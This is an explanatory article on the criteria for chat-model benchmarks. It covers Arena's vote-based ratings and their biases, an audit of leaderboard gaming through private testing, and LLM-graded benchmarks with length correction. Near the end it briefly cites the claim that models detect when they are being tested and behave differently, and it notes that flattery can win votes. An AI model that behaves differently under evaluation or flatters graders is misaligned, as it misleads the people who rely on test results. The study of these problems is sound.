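# Choosing benchmarks to evaluate chat models: criteria and trade-offs

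## What a chat benchmark consists of and what is being chosen

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A benchmark for chat models consists of a set of prompts, a way to grade the responses, and a way to combine the grades. Developers run benchmarks to see whether a change in training has helped, businesses run them to choose between products, and researchers and governments use the results to judge what a model can do and what risks it carries. Two benchmarks can rank the same two models in opposite orders, even if neither contains a mistake, because their makers chose different prompts and grading methods.

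### Why chat is hard to test

A program can check a school arithmetic problem because it has one right answer, but most of what people type into a chat model does not. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o classed 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that several different responses would be acceptable, and 8,817 as closed. This ratio of about three to one is only a rough guide, because the sample leaves out long requests and follow-up questions. More than half of the open-ended queries asked for creative writing. When 25 people compared the same two responses to an open-ended query, they often disagreed about which was better, and in those cases even a perfect grader would have no single verdict to reproduce.

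Free text is also hard to compare automatically. Open Evals, an evaluation team at the AI company Hugging Face, explains in its guidebook that two correct responses can look completely different, that one response can mix true and false statements, and that qualities such as helpfulness and style have no correct answer.

A test that asks only one question can also miss differences that appear later in a conversation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, and to Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Both correctly answered that buying bonds increases the money supply. They were then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated variations on "increasing the money supply",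 while Vicuna-13B explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

### The four parts

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, names the decisions that an evaluator has to make: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. For chat it helps to treat formatting and querying together and to divide scoring in two. That gives four parts:

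1. the source of the prompts
2. the conditions under which the model answers
3. the grader
4. the rule for combining the grades

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. In one of them, the user asks for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and sights worth seeing. The user then asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

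The researchers wrote this prompt by hand, along with the rest of the benchmark's questions, ten for each of eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. Prompts can also come from chat logs, exams or a language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 43.3% included handwritten items, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% used items generated by a language model. The source affects what a benchmark can test. Someone just back from Hawaii would probably paste in notes, name the people on the trip and ask for changes three or four times, and a handwritten one-sentence prompt doesn't test how a model handles any of that.

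The conditions include the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the maximum length of the response, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A tight length limit would cut the Hawaii post off before its end, and with a high temperature the model would write a different post on every run. Open Evals found that changing only the layout of the prompt could shift a single model's score on multiple-choice questions by up to 7 points. In a two-turn request, the conditions also include the model's own first response, because each model has to rewrite its own post and a short, plain one is easier to rewrite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade every model in the same way but leaves them more freedom over prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to know the best that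 a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to that model, which makes the results less comparable across models.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores each turn out of 10. A panel of travel editors or the user who made the request could grade the travel blog post instead, and a few lines of code could check whether every sentence starts with the letter A.

The overall score is a plain average of the grades from 160 turns, so a model whose rewrite earned 1 instead of 10 would lose less than 0.06 points. Such a small penalty matters much more if the one bad response is dangerous than if it is a clumsy blog post. For medical uses and chatbots that serve the public, Open Evals recommends measuring the worst performance instead of the average.

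### Ways of grading a response

The choice of grader is separate from the choice of grading method. Both people and model graders can use any of the methods below. A model grader is a language model that scores or compares responses (researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge").

Grading against a reference answer works where a correct answer exists. One MT-Bench question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some items, while 17.1% used model graders and 13.0% used human ratings. Their sample ends in 2024 and covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so it understates how common model graders are in tests of chat. The Hawaii post has no reference answer, and Zheng and colleagues considered older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap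 with a reference text, useless for requests like it. Code can still check parts of an open request, such as whether every sentence begins with A, but it will also pass an unreadable post that obeys the rule. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, consists entirely of conditions that code can check, such as word counts, required keywords and file formats.

On an absolute scale, the grader scores one response at a time, so the amount of grading grows only in proportion to the number of models. But a score of 7 has no fixed meaning, and Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss small differences between two models and may shift when the grader changes.

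Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of what a 7 means, because the grader only chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. The result is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties counting as half. According to Open Evals, model graders agree more closely with human preferences when they compare pairs than when they score responses on a scale. The number of comparisons grows quickly if every model is compared with every other, since 5 models make 10 pairs and 50 models make 1,225. A win rate also measures only relative quality, so the better of two bad Hawaii posts still wins.

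A rubric is a written list of criteria, each of which a response meets or fails. For the Hawaii request, it might require two cultural experiences, attractions that really exist, a first-person account and, in the rewrite, every sentence to start with the letter A. The results show which criteria a response failed. Somebody has to write the list, though, and whatever it omits has no effect on the grade, so a dull post can get full marks if no criterion covers charm.

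### Comprehensiveness, granularity and reproducibility

Comprehensiveness is how much a benchmark covers of what users ask and what can go wrong. Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better response, covers a wide range of requests because people can type whatever they choose. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. The lack of a fixed list of questions also makes it less reproducible. CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, observes that without such a list it is hard to know exactly what the models had to do.

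Granularity is how finely a benchmark breaks down its results, whether by task, skill, criterion or single prompt. IFEval is strong on granularity because it scores each condition in each instruction as pass or fail. It is weak on comprehensiveness because no condition tests whether the text is true, useful or pleasant to read.

An evaluation is reproducible if someone else, or the same team later, can rerun it and get the same result within a stated error. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with short known answers, reproduces well but covers a single skill. MT-Bench is harder to reproduce because its grader is a commercial model that its provider can change without notice, although its 80 prompts are public and fixed. Its coverage is also modest. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations in a standard form, describes it as limited to English and unsuitable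 for assessing safety, specialist expertise or fine-grained capability.

Having all three at once is difficult. Broad, natural requests rarely have reference answers, so they need human or model graders, whose verdicts are harder to repeat. A fine breakdown needs many prompts in every category, and each extra prompt costs money to run and grade. MT-Bench has ten questions per category, while Open Evals gives 100 samples as the usual minimum for an automatic benchmark. Benchmarks also rarely state the error in their results. Only 16.0% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

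### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark can do well on all three criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed to assess measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues break the inference into steps: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the known answer. The claim "this model reasons well" can fail at any step, for instance if the model has seen the problems in training.

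For the Hawaii rewrite, a check on the letter A is good evidence that the model followed one instruction and almost no evidence that it writes well. The temptation is to make the larger claim anyway, because the check is cheap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate grading creates pressure towards qualities that a machine can easily score. Definitions are a weak point too. Of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% used a contested definition, and benchmarks of alignment, with targets such as "harmlessness", often fell into this group. (These percentages are approximate: where two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately.)

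People use chat benchmarks to support three different claims: that a model is more capable, that people prefer it, and that it is better aligned. Capability is what a model can do, and preference is which responses people choose. Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend, including being honest and avoiding harm.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues clearly showed that capability and preference scores can change separately. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small base model, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 graded, more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95. With a training set some 77 times larger, MMLU reached 47.1 but MT-Bench only 6.00. The small set was enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly, and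 the knowledge added by the larger set hardly affected GPT-4's ratings. The models are long obsolete, and GPT-4 was a substitute for human readers. People's preferences also differ, and Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that model graders track human ratings less well on the responses where they do.

Preference and alignment are easier to confuse, partly because the terms overlap. Zheng and colleagues use "alignment with human preference" to mean, in effect, that people like the responses. They also concede that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score. An invented festival might make the Hawaii post livelier, and a voter who has never been there would not notice the error. A user who asks for instructions to make a poison may well prefer the model that supplies them. Capability doesn't ensure alignment either, since knowing more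 chemistry doesn't make a model less willing to help make the poison.

### From multiple choice to the present mix

Before 2022 most language models only continued a text, and multiple-choice tests suited them because an evaluator could compare the probabilities a model assigned to the listed answers. ARC (2018) used school science questions, HellaSwag (2019) involved choosing the most plausible next sentence, and MMLU (2020) drew on exams in many subjects. When chat models spread in 2023, these tests barely distinguished them from their base models, although users could clearly tell the difference. MT-Bench, Arena and IFEval date from that year. Since then models have reached top scores on many older tests, and test makers have responded with harder questions and with assistant tasks that require web search and other tools. In November 2025, Open Evals recommended comparing finished models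 on a mixture of instruction following, expert knowledge, competition mathematics, coding and tool use. The kinds of test have also begun to merge. The expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam have reference answers, but evaluators now often use a model grader to check responses against them, and Open Evals complains that the published scores are no longer comparable.

This history has produced four approaches to testing chat models. Arena has users write the prompts and judge the answers. MT-Bench and its successors give every model the same fixed prompts and use a language model to grade the answers. Broad suites such as HELM combine many tasks whose answers a program can check. Other tests check for one unwanted behaviour. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Advocates of these approaches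 disagree about whether a language model can replace human graders, whether to report one overall score or many specific ones, how reproducible results must be, and whether a higher score shows that a model is better aligned or only more capable or better liked.

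## Ranking models by users' votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena in April 2023. On the site, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. If they can't decide, they can keep talking to both models before they vote. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes.

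### The case for live votes

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, sets out the founders' case for ranking models by users' votes. Closed tests are a poor fit for open-ended requests, and their fixed questions can end up in training data. Arena's visitors supply new questions every day, so developers cannot collect them in advance, and there is no answer key to leak. Voting is blind, so a company's reputation does not influence the judgement.

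Visitors seem to ask about a wide range of things. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they got 600 clusters, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

The founders chose pairwise comparison because they could not hold thousands of strangers to one rubric. Later evidence supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed since their release. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years. The share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. (The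 researchers tracked voters by network address, so a few of these "individuals" may be households or offices.)

Over the same months of 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. If visitors had rated answers out of ten, an unchanged model would probably have seemed to get worse. Having visitors compare answers avoided that problem, but a win rate does not measure whether people were satisfied. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

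### From votes to scores

A simple win rate would punish a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If the strengths of models A and B are s_A and s_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Only the difference between strengths matters, so the researchers set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

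To find the strengths, a computer starts from arbitrary values and calculates how probable they make each recorded vote. Each vote adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.11 if the formula gave the actual winner a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave a 10% chance. The computer adjusts the strengths until no further change lowers the total penalty.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A beats C in 75 of 100, and B and C split their 100 votes evenly. No three strengths can reproduce all of these results, because A's odds of 1.5 to 1 against B and 3 to 1 against C imply that B should beat C two-thirds of the time. In the best fit, A beats B 65% of the time, A beats C 70% and B beats C 55%. B ranks above C, even though they split their votes, because B did better against A.

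This kind of indirect inference lets Arena rank models that users have never compared directly. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and even if Arena spread its votes evenly, each pair would have only about a hundred. Arena actually shows some pairs far more often than others. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, so that frequent pairs do not dominate the fit.

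To get the familiar four-digit ratings, Arena multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. The scale comes from chess. On it, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is the rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The top two models on 22 November 2026 were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. The gap of 7 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)), which is 0.510. Voters who picked a winner between the two would therefore choose the top model 51 times in 100. The table applies the same formula to other models on that day's leaderboard.

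| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon | Rating | Gap | Expected share of wins for Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 46 | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

Granite 4.1 8B, a small model more than 200 points behind the top-ranked model, should still win more than one in five comparisons against it. When a new model takes first place, its lead is usually too small for a single user to notice.

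Small gaps in score also need many votes to be reliable. Chiang and colleagues calculate a margin of error for each score and define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. When there are few votes, the ranges are wide and the order is uncertain. In one small category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leading model had 1,503 points, plus or minus 47, from 179 votes, and its rank could have been anything from 1st to 38th.

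The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a model's strength is the same for every kind of request, but in Chiang and colleagues' own tests it varied by topic. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a model grader compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. The overall score is therefore an average over whatever visitors ask. Software and IT requests weigh heavily in the overall score, since that category on Arena (2026) held 3,086,586 votes in November 2026, about a third of all text votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led the category by one point.

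### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, so a developer can gain votes by changing how a model presents its answers. Arena's remedy, called style control, adds these features to the regression. In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that A wins), the extended formula is

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in formatting)

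with a separate term for each kind of formatting. The computer estimates the b's from the votes along with the strengths. It can separate the two because the same model gives a longer answer than its opponent in some battles and a shorter one in others. If voters favour whichever answer is longer, regardless of which model wrote it, the length term absorbs that preference.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.405 and a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are longer and the extra length accounts for 0.2 of the log-odds, only the remaining 0.205 reflects a difference in strength. A's lead then falls to about 36 points, so it would win about 55% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

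Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model conversations into battles partway through, and it began counting these votes in May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias.

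The style correction has three weaknesses. It treats length as a matter of style, so it can lower a model's score for longer answers that are better because they include a step or a warning that shorter ones lack. It also adjusts only for what Arena measures, so flattery and a confident tone, which can also win votes, still affect the score unless someone finds a way to measure them. Finally, the same correction does not suit every use. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in web search and returned to the ordinary formula for that leaderboard while it studied the problem.

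### What voters notice and miss

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against more careful judgements. They took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them again without seeing the models' names. The students had to check facts with tools such as a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle.

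| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Visitors agree with experts | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, visitors | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

The founders think these figures support the quality of the votes, and the agreement is well above chance. They attribute disagreements among the experts mostly to prompts without a right answer. The additional disagreement between visitors and experts arose mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

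These errors helped the weaker model in both match-ups. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13B is about 250 points on Arena's scale based on the visitors' win rate, and about 330 and 370 based on the experts' win rates. When voters miss errors, win rates move towards 50%, and a real difference in accuracy looks smaller. In both match-ups, GPT-4 Turbo faced a far weaker model. The leaders in November 2026 were a few points apart, so votes between them may not agree with experts as often.

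Some faults, like the invented festival in the Hawaii post, are almost impossible for a voter to notice. A broken program or a made-up court case may look right until someone runs the program or searches for the case. Conversations on Arena were also short, averaging 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024, so a model would rarely lose a vote for contradicting itself in the tenth turn.

Chiang and colleagues say their study covers helpfulness but "overlooks" safety, and they recommend a separate mechanism for it. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses records of models carrying out tasks with tools.

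### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored near the top of Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download. The released version ranked far lower once Arena had collected votes on it. Arena revised its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to voters. In November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 260th of 427 models, although many of the models above it were newer.

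The episode showed that a developer could enter one model and release another. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules gave a few large companies further advantages. They combined public vote records, battles they collected from the site and data from the AI company Cohere. Their audit ran from January 2024 to April 2025 and covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers.

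The first advantage was private testing. Some companies could enter several unreleased versions under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the Llama 4 release.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. On the leaderboard of November 2026, 20 points separated first place from fifth. Singh and colleagues report that choosing the best version raised the score both in simulations and in a trial with their own private versions. Real versions differ, so the winner may also be one that people prefer. New votes after the release can separate luck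 from real preference, because only the part of the score due to luck disappears.

The second advantage was data, because companies whose models appear in more battles see more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days, models from a company such as OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, ten times the highest share for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

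To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This weakens the founders' argument about fresh prompts, because future visitors will ask for much the same kinds of thing as current ones, even though developers can't see the exact questions in advance. The experiment doesn't show how much training on Arena data has affected any company's place on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a different test and Singh and colleagues could not see what the companies had trained on. Some of the gain may also be real improvement at answering people's questions.

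The third complaint concerned models that vanished from the site. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had stopped appearing in battles, and that 64% of those removed without notice were open-weight or fully open-source. Removal can distort the scores of the models that remain. The Bradley-Terry model compares a retired model with a new one through their shared opponents, which works only if voters would judge the old battles the same way today. If visitors now ask harder questions than they did when the retired model last appeared, its score reflects an easier test.

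Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, or had submitted models themselves. They disclose this in the paper and explain that they began the study after noticing how rarely visitors saw one of their models, Aya Expanse. Their interest is a reason to check the estimates of each company's share, which depend on how the researchers combined incomplete data. It matters less for the statistical argument about picking the best of several scores, which readers can verify with a few lines of code.

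Arena rejected the charge of unfairness. It replied that any developer could submit more models, and that a company which chose to submit fewer had not suffered unfair treatment. It has nevertheless changed several rules since, as Arena records:

- In July 2025, it introduced a new weighting, under which battles count for less the more often they appear. This made the margins of error wider and produced more ties.
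- In the same month, it strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts that try to reveal a model's name, which affect less than 4%.
- In September 2025, it began to remove votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.
- Also in September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for the score of any model that it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in.

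The label deals with lucky scores, provided that readers notice it and Arena waits for enough votes. It does not meet Singh and colleagues' main demand that Arena publish the score of every version a company tests, including the ones it drops. They also asked for a public limit on private versions, for instance three at a time. The new weighting makes the scores fairer when some models appear more often than others, but the companies whose models appear more often still receive more data.

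### Who votes

Even a perfectly fair vote would measure the taste of the people who take part. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The audience has since grown a great deal, with LMArena (2026) claiming more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. But these users are still volunteers, and a larger group of volunteers isn't necessarily more like the general population.

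The mix of voters can decide which model ranks first. Suppose programmers cast a third of the votes and prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, while everyone else prefers A in only 47%. Model A then wins 51.3% overall, a lead of about 9 points on the Elo scale. If programmers cast only 5% of the votes and each group's preferences stay the same, A wins 47.7% and B ranks first.

Two other rankings try to control who votes. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs SEAL Showdown and draws its voters from its own network of contributors. Because Scale knows details such as their country, age, education and profession, it can publish separate rankings for different groups, whereas Arena mostly divides its votes by type of prompt. Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, goes further and selects voters by demographic group so that it can weight the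 results to match a national population.

For a public body that wants to know which model would suit a country's residents, a sample of this kind is better evidence than a much larger number of votes from volunteers. The prompts can be less realistic, though, because a paid participant may write one only to complete the task, whereas many of Arena's visitors want the answer. Recruited voters are also no better than volunteers at spotting a false statement about a subject they don't know. A new operator's independence can still be questioned, since Meta, whose models compete in such rankings, bought a large stake in Scale in 2025.

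### Arena as a business

Arena began as an academic project and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It launched the paid service in September 2025 and says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. LMArena's announcement of January 2026 reported $150 million in new investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and annualized sales of more than $30 million. By June, annualized sales had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). That income depends on how much customers use the service, so it could fall quickly if a few large developers stopped ordering evaluations. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that the company had raised a further $200 million at that valuation.

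Arena maintains that it is independent. It argued in a statement carried in October by Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* that fixed tests stop working once models detect they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how models behave with real people. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena tells its users that by voting they are "guiding AI towards your values".

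None of these reports suggests that paying customers get better ranks, and Arena would risk its whole business if it sold places. The more likely problem is that developers who know more about what Arena's visitors like can train their models to please them. Singh and colleagues described this problem before the paid service existed, and Arena now sells detailed analysis of visitors' preferences. A high rank is still good evidence that visitors prefer a model's answers, but it may partly reflect how much the developer has learned about those visitors.

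## Fixed prompts graded by a language model

Arena needs thousands of votes to rank a model, and most developers can't wait for that many votes to find out whether a change in training has helped. Many instead give each new version of a model a fixed set of prompts and have a language model grade the responses.

### The case for a fixed set

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that testing one model cost $20 on their own benchmark, Arena-Hard, and $10 on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. The cheaper of the two scores in *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes ten minutes and costs $5. At these prices a team can test several versions of a model in a day.

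Every model answers the same prompts, so no model can do better just because it got easier questions. The grader can also output an explanation with its verdict, so a developer can read why a response lost. Zheng and colleagues count this as an advantage over a vote alone.

New prompts are cheap too. Li and colleagues paid about $500 to have GPT-4 Turbo sort through 200,000 prompts from Arena, and they estimate that an open model could have done it for $45. By comparison, GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions by experts, cost over $120,000 to write.

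Finally, the rankings resemble those from human votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 with Arena's public vote, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer who can get almost the same ranking from a $10 run has little reason to wait for the vote.

### How the main benchmarks work

**MT-Bench** is a set of 80 two-turn questions covering writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Zheng and colleagues give the grader, GPT-4, the whole conversation when it judges the second turn, because GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the earlier responses when they split the turns into separate prompts.

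**AlpacaEval** has 805 single-turn instructions that resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The tested model and a baseline model respond to each instruction, and a grader estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. Many of the instructions are easy. Lin and colleagues found "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. They classed only 6% of the instructions as coding and 3% as mathematics.

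**Arena-Hard** consists of 500 difficult prompts that Li and colleagues filtered from Arena. They removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that averaged less than 5, which removed subjects like "Flirty Texting Strategies" and kept game development and mathematical proofs. Finally, they took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

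The Arena-Hard grader first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's response with a baseline's and chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

When Li and colleagues applied this filtering to WildChat, model rankings from 250 filtered prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena's, compared with 0.46 for 250 random prompts. The filtering also narrows the benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that over 57% of Arena-Hard's prompts are about coding and debugging, so a model that writes well but programs badly will do poorly.

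**WildBench** is designed to keep the natural mix of requests. Lin and colleagues started from a million WildChat conversations, removed requests that three language models all rated as easy, and sampled the rest in the same proportions as the original data. After human review, 1,024 tasks remained, with up to four earlier turns of conversation included. The average request is 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval.

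Each WildBench task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which two language models drafted and people reviewed. In one task, a user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with facts and references to ancient Indian history. Its checklist covers the length, language, data and references, among other things. The grader works through the questions and gives a single overall verdict, which the answers guide but don't determine.

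WildBench has two scores. The cheaper one is a grade from 1 to 10. The other compares each response with responses from three baseline models, one weak, one middling and one strong. A response gets 1 point if it is "much better" than the baseline's, 0.5 if it is "slightly better", 0 for a tie, -0.5 if it is slightly worse and -1 if it is much worse. Using baselines of different strengths helps to separate models at every level, since a poor model loses almost every comparison with a very strong one.

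*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that runs several of these benchmarks, and lists the original set-ups of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table also includes WildBench.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Original grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 with two turns | none for the score out of 10 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
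| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard prompts, 250 creative writing | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for writing | Gemini 2.5, or GPT-4.1 as the default in the code |
| WildBench | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 Turbo |

### The length correction in AlpacaEval

Model graders, like Arena's voters, tend to favour longer responses. To show how much this could distort AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues tested the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, against its own ordinary responses. Its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to answer "with as much detail as possible", and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

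Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. It uses a regression that predicts the grader's preference from three terms:

log-odds(grader prefers model m) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, φ_m measures how much length affects the model's results, and the tanh function flattens out for large differences in length, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. The third term reflects how hard instruction x is for the baseline (γ_x) and how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty (ψ).

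The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of all 805 instructions from the results of every model on the leaderboard.
2. Keep these difficulties fixed and fit the other numbers for each model separately, so that adding a new model does not change the old scores.
3. Set the difference in length to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the second term disappears.
4. Turn the remaining log-odds for each instruction into a probability and average the 805 probabilities.

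Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a first term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8. On an instruction of average difficulty, where the third term is zero, its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the total is 0.21 and the model has a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total would be −0.4 and the chance would be 40%.

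The table gives win rates, in per cent, for responses to the concise, ordinary and detailed instructions.

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
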